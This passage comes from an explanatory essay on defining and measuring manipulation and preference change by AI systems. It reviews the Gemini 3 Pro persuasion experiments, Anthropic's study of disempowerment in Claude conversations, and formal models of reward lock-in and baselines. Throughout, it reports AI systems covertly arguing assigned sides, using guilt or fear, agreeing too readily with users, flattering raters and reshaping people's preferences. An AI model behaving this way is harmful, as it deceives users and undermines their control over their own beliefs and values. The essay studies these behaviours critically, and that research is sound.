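Depending on the account, a researcher therefore has to find out what Anna noticed, whether her beliefs and feelings are sound, or why Ben chose his method. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. He thinks cases of manipulation only resemble one another to different degrees, with no sharp boundary around them.

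### Bad methods and bad results

Manipulation can be good for its target, as in the encyclopedia's example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and teaches her to think critically. Manipulation can also fail, as it would if Anna laughed at Carl and went on her trip. Honest advice can turn out badly, as when a friend gives Anna sound reasons to buy a house that later floods.

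Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from trying to subvert somebody's reasoning, and they hold that manipulation always involves it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the changed belief or behaviour is against the person's interests. If Anna sees through Carl's attempt and ignores it, she may still have a complaint against him for trying, though "harm" is an odd word for an attempt that failed.

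The distinction matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But before releasing a language model, a company can observe what it writes far more easily than what later happens to readers. If manipulative writing reliably predicted changed minds, counting instances of it would be an easy way to estimate both kinds of harm.

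### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the company's language model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one each on public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they might rate their support for police use of live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In the health experiments, they compared two fictional food supplements, one more effective and the other with a lower risk of side effects.

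About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this second group, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. For the rest, its instructions didn't mention such techniques and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone.

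Participants then gave their view again. Those who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model counted as *flipped* if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started on the same side, or exactly in the middle, counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least half the remaining way to the end of the scale. Participants could also act on their new view, for instance by signing a petition or by giving up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

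The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| | Cards | Gemini without instructions to manipulate | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46%† | 49%† |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55%† | 56%† |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 34% | 39%† | 40%† |
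| Policy: would donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62%† | 65%† |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42%† | 49%† |
| Finance: wanted to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60%† | 62%† |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%† |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50%† | 59% |
| Health: wanted to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: would pay for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

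The conversations changed beliefs more than behaviour. In the policy experiments, talking to Gemini instead of reading the cards raised the share of people who flipped by 14 to 18 percentage points. It raised the share willing to sign a petition by 5 to 7 points, and the share willing to donate by less than 3 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance. The results for flipped beliefs clearly support this, but when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, it strengthened fewer people's beliefs in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Its advantage over the cards was largest in finance because the cards strengthened so few people's beliefs there. The cards are only one possible baseline, and a less persuasive set would make any conversation look more powerful.

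On health topics, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

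Many participants seem not to have realised that Gemini had taken a side. After the policy conversations, they rated it 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 on average for offering a balanced and objective perspective, as we would expect if its influence was hidden. This held equally for the version told not to deceive.

Indian participants were more willing than participants from other countries to act on their views in policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened those views. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions.

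### Do manipulative techniques work?

To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search Gemini's replies for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around someone
- raising doubts about someone's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

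An open guilt trip is on this list, so the count fits Noggle's account better than the hidden-influence view.

Among the experiments, the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in those on policy. In these, 30.3% of replies contained at least one technique when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was only given a side to argue. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which a model played the participant. The figures there were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when Gemini was instructed simply to help the person decide. Giving Gemini a side to argue therefore made such replies more than ten times as common in the simulations.

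On policy questions, using manipulative techniques more often didn't noticeably help. The share of replies containing a technique more than tripled under instructions to manipulate, but the share of people who flipped was 49% instead of 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three policy outcomes didn't differ significantly either. In finance and health, the instructions significantly changed three of the eight outcomes, and all three were beliefs. Nobody knows whether the techniques caused those changes, because nobody counted them in those two areas.

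People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it raised doubts about their surroundings or maligned an out-group. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons they made.

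The model that did the counting was unreliable in difficult cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline ones. On a small sample of the borderline examples, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance, and agreed with laypeople even less. This isn't surprising, since philosophers disagree about whether an open guilt trip is manipulation.

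Errors in counting would make any real link between techniques and success look weaker. But they can't explain why the two versions did equally well on policy, because that comparison depends on which instructions Gemini received, not on the count. The equal results are good evidence that a company can't estimate a model's influence just by counting guilt trips and scare tactics.

### Persuasion by facts

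These models may persuade people through information rather than guilt and fear. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which Akbulut and colleagues cite, reports large experiments on political persuasion. How well a model persuaded people depended mostly on how rich in facts its replies were, and less on the model's size or on tailoring messages to the individual. Lin and co-authors (2025) similarly found that models persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

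Matz and co-authors (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, while Hackenburg and co-authors found that tailoring had only small effects. The findings may differ partly because the two teams meant different things by tailoring.

Whether persuading people with facts counts as the honest teacher's method depends on which facts one chooses. Suppose Ben knows ten true and equally important facts about his tea, five in its favour and five against, and tells Anna only the first five. She believes nothing false about any particular point, but her opinion of the tea is too high. Ben can do this without using any of the eight techniques. By Noggle's standard, he has drawn her attention away from half of what matters. By Klenk's, he manipulated her if he chose the facts for their effect on sales, without caring whether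 they gave her a fair picture. All the models and cards in the DeepMind experiments argued for one side, so the results can't separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of leaving reasons out.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a topic someone else had chosen. *Who's in Charge?* instead examines 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. Claude models screened and rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. In a separate check, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of severity of a human's rating.

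The ratings cover three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

- *Reality distortion* is a move towards false beliefs, for example when Claude confirms that technical glitches prove someone is spying on the user.
- *Value judgement distortion* is a move towards judgements that don't reflect the user's own values, for example when Claude declares a partner toxic and the user accepts the verdict.
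- *Action distortion* is a move towards actions that don't fit those values, for example when the user sends a break-up message that Claude wrote.

Anthropic published these approximate rates for conversations with the *potential* for each kind:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
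| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in under 1% of conversations about software. Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Severe ratings are also sensitive to small errors because true severe cases are so rare. If the rating model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, these errors would make up about two thirds of the conversations rated severe for reality distortion. The comparison between relationships and software is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

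In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented false information, which it seldom did. Users typically asked for its verdict or for a ready-made message, and accepted what they got. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Agreeing with someone who asks to hear that they are right is not covert, although the user may not realise how readily the assistant agrees with everyone. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, so on his account much depends on whether a model can try to do anything. Klenk's account fits more easily, since Claude is indifferent to people's reasons if it agrees because they like agreement, whether or not they are right.

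### Potential and realised change

*Who's in Charge?* explains what it means by "potential" with the example of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about an illness. The doctor could easily lead the patient astray, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does and on what the patient wants.

A single conversation rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for distortion, then looked for signs that it had become real. Signs of realised reality distortion, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Signs of realised action distortion appeared in about 1 in 5,600, where some users wrote that they had sent Claude's message and regretted it at once, or that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no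 realised distortions of value judgement.

They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true.

The researchers also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average, which matters if developers train models to earn approval. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgements against their own values, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval is therefore least useful as a warning when users have been misled, because they don't know that what they believe is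 false.

Like Ben's sales talk, these distortions needn't lower anyone's POWER or empowerment, because a user who sends the break-up message Claude wrote for her could still have written her own.

### Minutes or months

Akbulut and colleagues asked for people's final views in the same session as the conversation, and then told them about the deception. Their results therefore can't show how long the new views would have lasted. After a policy conversation, 49% of people were on Gemini's side, compared with 31% of those who had read the cards. A month later, the first figure might have fallen to 36%, leaving only 5 of the original 18 percentage points, or it might still have been 49%.

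It is also unclear how far the experiments changed what people *want*. In finance, participants had to split money in the way that would earn the most over five years, so someone who moved money into the risky fund had changed a belief about how to make a profit, not a desire for profit. In health, a person might switch supplements because they now believed the side effects were unlikely, or because they minded them less. Opinions about policy combine beliefs about what a law would do with wishes about what it should do, and a single number from 0 to 100 doesn't separate the two.

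*Who's in Charge?* covers real decisions, but treats every conversation separately. In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Individual users might have come to rely on Claude more, or different people might have been using it or giving ratings. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, along with similar people who didn't use an assistant, and ask them separately what they want and what they believe.

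Even then, they would need to decide which values to count as a person's own. *Who's in Charge?* compares people's judgements and actions with values they already hold. If an assistant gradually changed those values, the user's later judgements would match the new ones, so the conversations would look less and less distorting.

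## What happens when changing preferences are written into the model?

Researchers can't use an ordinary Markov decision process to judge an assistant that gradually changes someone's values, because the reward function, which represents those values, is fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a version in which the reward function can change. They then compared eight answers to the question of which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve, and found problems with all of them.

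In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the situation at each step has two parts. The state $s$ describes the outside world, as in the house with locking doors. The *cognitive state* $\theta$ (theta) describes the person, and includes anything that affects how they judge things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule covers both parts:

$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

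Here $a_t$ is the AI system's action, so a single action can change both the world and the person.

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any event, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. While Anna loves coffee, for example, her reward function can assign a low value to a future in which she happily drinks tea.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

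Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. His two reward functions disagree about both actions:

| | By his natural preferences | By his converted preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |

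Suppose the system's reward at each step comes from the preferences Bob has at that step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step, when he still dislikes them, and 100 at each later step:

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

Over two steps, converting him earns a total reward of 0, which is less than the 20 for doing nothing, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the system converts him. If the steps go on forever and the system discounts later rewards, it converts him whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.55.

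Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. A system rewarded in this way will move a person into the second state if it plans far enough ahead and can get a higher average reward per step there than the best average it could get in the first.

Now suppose the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts in his natural state, the system gets a reward of 10 per step for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories, so it leaves him alone. But if he is already converted when the system learns his preferences, it gets 100 per step for keeping him that way. If he recovered, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because while he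 is converted he would keep asking for conspiracy theories.

### Normative ambiguity

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best according to one reward function, while always showing them is best according to the other. If he only ever cared about how fast pages loaded, his situation would not be ambiguous, however much his politics changed.

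Better information about Bob wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer in the model already knows all of Bob's possible reward functions and exactly how each action would change him.

Bob gains 200 and loses only 100 from three steps of conspiracy theories. Even if these numbers are right, concluding that he is better off assumes that rewards at different times can be added up, and that 100 means the same to him before and after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute both assumptions.

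They also note that if Bob is asked for the numbers and knows how the system will use them, he could exaggerate. If he rates conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100 in his natural state, converting him is worthwhile only if there are at least 13 steps. A low enough rating would rule out converting him for any fixed number of steps. But once converted, he could exaggerate in the other direction, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

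### Eight objectives

The table lists the eight objectives and what a system following each would do in two examples. Bob begins unconverted, and the system plans at least three steps ahead. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. He will not try to become one unless the system encourages him.

| Objective | What judges each step | Bob | Derek |
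|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
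| Myopic reward | The person's current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
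| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The first six can all permit unwanted influence. Real-time reward resembles training a recommender system to get as many clicks as possible over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because their earlier objections don't count. The system would convert Bob even if there were only one step, since afterwards he would rate that step at 100, compared with 10 if the system had done nothing. The system encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns at the end, so he approves of the years he spent miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model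 can then earn a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

A system that serves people's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as it does with Derek and Charlie. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his initial preferences. But by his new preferences his score is −5, because he is worried and still missing his target.

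Looking only one step ahead prevents some kinds of influence, such as converting Bob, where the benefit comes later, but it encourages others. Clickbait gets more attention than news at first but leaves users disillusioned, and a system that optimises only for the next click will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. Relying on the preferences people would have developed anyway avoids some lock-in but doesn't prevent influence that those preferences favour, as with Derek. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them is the problem the other objectives were meant to avoid.

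The last two objectives rule out nearly all action. Under constrained real-time reward, the system must leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the examples, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto unambiguous desirability", allows influence if nobody the person could become would object. The system may follow a policy $\pi$ only if, for every reachable cognitive state $\theta$, it does at least as well as the policy of doing nothing:

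$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $R_\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved by one standard without getting worse by another. Dixit and Norman looked for similar agreement when they judged advertising by buyers' earlier and later tastes. In Bob's case, every conspiracy theory lowers the expected total under his natural preferences, so the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should reconsider building a system that has no unambiguously good actions available.

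But ParetoUD would let the system make Charlie anxious, because each of his possible reward functions gives a higher reward to drinking two units than one, and none of them compares being anxious with being calm. Carroll and colleagues list this result as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changes in preferences, such as Charlie's wish not to be frightened into drinking more.

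### Adding preferences to the state

Treating Bob's preferences as one more fact about the world may seem simpler. The state would then record whether he is converted, and an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward function would be enough.

But that function needs a number for the case in which Bob is converted and the system shows him a conspiracy theory. If the modeller enters 100, the function scores the outcome by Bob's current preferences, and the system converts him as before. If the modeller enters −100, the function scores it by his natural preferences, even after he has lost them. The model works equally well with either number.

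Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective that scores a whole course of events can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. The modeller stores the full history in the state and gives the entire score as a single reward at the last step. So a modeller can always write an answer to the ambiguity into the model, but has to choose the answer first.

### The same numbers with a better story

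Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and is glad it did. She then wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't like it at the time.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's example the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Nudging her corresponds to showing him conspiracy theories, and her becoming energised corresponds to his being converted. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No objective that uses only the rewards and transitions can lead to both outcomes. Systems that optimise real-time reward change both people, and systems that follow ParetoUD change neither.

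Nudging Diana may not be right, since she could have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace. The argument requires only that the right answer *could* differ between the two cases. If it does, a formula that uses only this structure can't give the right answer in both.

One could object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, since conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. A modeller could add both facts to the state or the rewards. Carroll and colleagues reply that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice, and that the rewards a system learns from people could easily come out the same in both cases.

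I think the objection succeeds for Bob and Diana, because a richer model could distinguish them. So the argument doesn't show that no formal model can describe bad influence. But whoever builds the richer model has to decide which facts matter, and people disagree about this, as they do about what counts as manipulation.

### Later proposals

Researchers have since applied these ideas to chatbots, moral judgements and whole populations. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) discuss AI companions that people become attached to. They define *social reward hacking* as a system using social cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that improve its short-term score, for instance by prolonging conversations, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. They ask how a companion should balance a user's present wishes against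 their future ones, but offer no rule for deciding. They write that it remains challenging to tell legitimate preference change from undue influence.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while an AI system is learning from them. If the change is legitimate, for example because they have thought the matter through, the system should give more weight to their later judgements. If their answers merely fluctuate, it should use methods that tolerate noise. This advice is sensible once someone has worked out which kind of change it is, but people whose judgements changed for illegitimate reasons might also say that they had thought the matter through.

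The most ambitious proposal comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern the whole path that a person's preferences take. In their model, preferences have four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

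- **Inner coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement.** By the preferences they end up with, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** It must not move preferences too far or too fast from the course they would take under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences.
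- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran don't test the constraints on Bob and Diana, but the two cases show which of them help. Reflective endorsement doesn't help, because Bob will approve of his conversion once converted. Bounded influence doesn't help either. If we count each person's natural state as 0 and changed state as 1, Bob and Diana change by the same amount, so any limit that protects Bob also stops the trainer.

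Epistemic integrity does distinguish them, as long as the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells the truth. Kanwal and Tran can state this constraint because they record beliefs separately from preferences, while Carroll and colleagues combine the two in $\theta$. Like Lukes's "power to mislead", the constraint covers only false beliefs.

The formula for bounded influence also misses some kinds of influence, because it compares only a person's *average* preferences under the two policies. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to push Anna strongly towards tea or equally strongly towards coffee. Her average preferences haven't changed, so the formula would register no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible results would fix this, and Kanwal and Tran mention suitable measures for preferences that take the form of probability distributions.

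They leave open where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they accept that protecting people's existing preferences can be wrong when those preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They write that once a model includes preference change, alignment is "underdetermined without further normative commitments". Their constraints make it clearer which commitments a designer has to make.

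Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build on this work to model whole populations in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person has values $V$, and their assistant has a picture $M$ of those values, which it updates at a rate $\lambda$. The assistant pulls the person towards its picture with strength $\alpha$. Experience pulls them with strength $w$ towards $E$, the values that would serve them best in their current environment. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people,

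$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t),\qquad V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t).$$

Now let $E$ move steadily by $v$ per step. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at the same speed, with $M$ trailing $V$ by $v/\lambda$. Substituting this into the second equation gives the distance by which the person's values trail the environment:

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With $v=0.01$ and $w=0.1$, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.1$ widens the gap to 0.4, because it keeps pulling them towards what they used to value. The effect is smaller if the assistant updates faster. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people and circumstances change, or they risk locking in old values.

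This explains how lock-in could happen without anyone intending it. But the model treats falling behind $E$ as a loss, so it judges people's values by an outside standard. If fitting in at Anna's office meant learning to love tea, she would be worse off by this standard if she still preferred coffee. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical claims, and that resisting a social process may sometimes be a moral necessity.

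The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose Bob's natural preferences get a weight of $p$ and his converted ones get $1-p$. Each step of conspiracy theories then scores $100-200p$, and each step of doing nothing scores $110p-100$. The result depends on the weights. The system leaves him alone only if $p$ is above about 0.65, so with equal weights it converts him.

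### What the model adds to a measure of power

In a dynamic-reward model, Anna moves from one cognitive state to another when Ben makes her want tea. A measure based on such a model could detect this change, which POWER misses, and could also count how many cognitive states an influencer can bring about.

It could also report how much better or worse a change is by each standard. Each step of conspiracy theories is 110 worse than doing nothing by Bob's natural preferences, and 200 better by his converted preferences. A measure of power that combined these into one number would have to weight them using one of the eight objectives or some other rule.

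In practice, researchers would first have to find out which cognitive states people can be in and what leads from one to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many people, assuming that they share the same possible states and move between them in the same ways. They define someone's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from how that person currently judges things. A technique that can't distinguish contentment from fear might therefore assign Anna the same reward function whether she has come to like tea or is afraid to ask for coffee.

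The model also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is one of the two available actions. A social media feed has no such action, because it has to show people something, and whatever it shows may influence them.

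## Compared with what has someone's mind been changed?

Ben now runs a news feed. Before Anna starts reading it, her support for a road toll is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later it is 70. Suppose it would instead have been 60 with a feed that picked articles at random, 80 with a rival's feed, and 30 if she had spent the time talking to her friend Carl.

| Ben's feed compared with | Anna's support in that case | Ben's influence |
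|---|---|---|
| Her view at the start | 40 | +30 |
| A random feed | 60 | +10 |
| The rival's feed | 80 | −10 |
| Talking to Carl | 30 | +40 |

All four figures are correct. Ben can truthfully say that Anna likes the toll less than she would have with his rival, and a critic using a different baseline can also truthfully say that Ben raised her support by 40 points.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) wrote that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" Lukes's theory also requires an answer, since it depends on what people would otherwise have wanted. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, ask the same question about "amplification", a term that several proposed American and European laws used without defining it precisely.

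### Five possible baselines

Anna's view at the start is the easiest baseline to find, because a researcher only has to ask her. But she might have changed her mind anyway. If smog had closed the city's schools that month, people who had never seen Ben's feed would also have become more favorable to the toll, and a researcher using this baseline would attribute the smog's effect to Ben. The economists who judged advertising by buyers' earlier tastes avoided this problem only because they were asking whether buyers gained, not who had changed their tastes.

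Comparing Anna with an Anna who never opened the feed accounts for the smog, but she would have done something else with the time. If she was equally likely to read the rival's feed or talk to Carl, she would have ended up at 55 on average, which makes Ben's influence 15. But she would have ended up far from 55 in either case.

It is also hard to find people whom a popular feed hasn't reached. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) point out in *Making Amplification Measurable* that people in a control group still interact with everyone else. If half the town reads Ben's feed and argues about it over dinner, the other half may change its mind too, and the comparison will understate his influence. A longer trial gives such effects more time to spread, but a short one may end before users have adapted to a new algorithm, which took three to six months in some experiments.

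A random feed removes Ben's choice of articles but still reflects the choices of whoever wrote them. If nine in ten of the available articles favour the toll, most of the articles in a random feed will too. A feed's effect also depends on how readers use it. In the simulations in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), users who blindly followed recommendations ended up with niche content, while users who chose according to their preferences consumed *less* content on extreme topics than they would have without a recommender. The same recommender can therefore seem to push people towards extremes or away from them, depending on how the researcher models its users.

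One could instead compare Ben's feed with what people usually see. This is practical when a company has kept the old system running for some of its users. Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016 but left 1% of users with a chronological one, and researchers later used the two groups to compare how widely politicians' tweets spread. But a chronological feed isn't neutral. According to Stray and colleagues, it favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam, and on a site like YouTube a list of every new video would be useless. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measures amplification against each user's own history, so even a random recommender gets an amplification score.

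What people usually see may itself be manipulative. If every feed in town would take Anna from 40 to 70, none of them has any influence when compared with the others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* warns that defining amplification as a departure from a baseline feed can make the choices built into that baseline seem neutral. A weak baseline causes the opposite error, overstating influence, as with the finance cards in the Gemini experiments.

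The last candidate is the view Anna would endorse on reflection. Philosophers have imagined an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody can put Anna into that state and ask her. The gap between her actual view and this baseline also measures how far she is from her own considered view, not how much Ben influenced her. Suppose an ideally informed Anna would settle on 70. If Ben got her to 70 with invented statistics, his influence would be counted as zero. If she had never met him and stayed at 40, she would be 30 points from the baseline even though nobody had influenced her.

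It is easier to ask the real Anna. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge can produce this judgment, and proposes that the person should agree both before and after the nudge. These tests could help decide whether Ben's influence was acceptable, but they don't measure how large it was.

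### When either influencer would have been enough

Suppose Anna's aunt and Ben both argue for the toll. Either alone would have raised Anna's support from 40 to 70, and together they also raise it to 70. If we measure each person's influence by removing only that person, each has an influence of zero, as when they both praised tea.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper has this problem, since its baseline is a system that does nothing. If Anna's aunt is part of the world that Ben's feed acts in, the feed makes no difference compared with that baseline, so by the paper's definition it has no influence.

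We could treat the two as a group with an influence of 30, but they may never have met, and we can't tell from the total what either contributed. Game theorists divide such totals with the *Shapley value*. They imagine the influencers arriving one at a time, record how much each adds, and average over all orders. Ben adds 30 if he comes first and nothing if he comes second, so he gets 15, and so does the aunt. With ten equally persuasive influencers, each would get 3. By this measure, no newspaper would be very influential in a town where ten newspapers push the same view, although residents could hardly escape that view.

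To find out what Ben is *able* to do, we could measure his effect when everyone else is silent. That effect is 30, however many others agree with him. This fits Lukes's later view that power is a capacity. But if the others are never silent, the figure describes a situation that never occurs.

The −10 in the first table has a similar cause. Anna's support rose by 30 points while she read Ben's feed, but his rival would have raised it by 40, so Ben is counted as having lowered it by 10.

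### Wants that others have already shaped

Bradshaw's objection to Lukes seems to count against every baseline, because without what her parents, teachers and neighbours taught her, Anna would have no opinion of the toll to compare with her actual one.

The objection succeeds against any baseline that is supposed to reveal what Anna *really* wants, but a comparison doesn't need such a baseline. A farmer can measure how much a fertiliser adds to a harvest without finding a field that nobody has ever farmed. Likewise, the effect of Ben's feed compared with a random one is the difference between two futures for the same Anna, with the same parents and teachers. That difference is 10 points whether her upbringing was admirable or oppressive, so we can't use it to work out which it was.

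Anna's own choices of which articles to open have also influenced her. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) separates the recommender's part from the user's. Several bots first watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube can't tell their preferences apart. One then continues as a real user did, while the others follow fixed rules for choosing what to watch. The difference between what they watch estimates how much the user's own choices contributed. Bots have no opinions to change, though, so the method measures the recommender's effect on what people watch, not on what they come to want.

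### A random feed as the natural course

Two technical proposals from 2022 build a baseline into the training of an AI system. One of them, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), addresses systems that plan for long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so such a system can get more engagement by changing what its users like.

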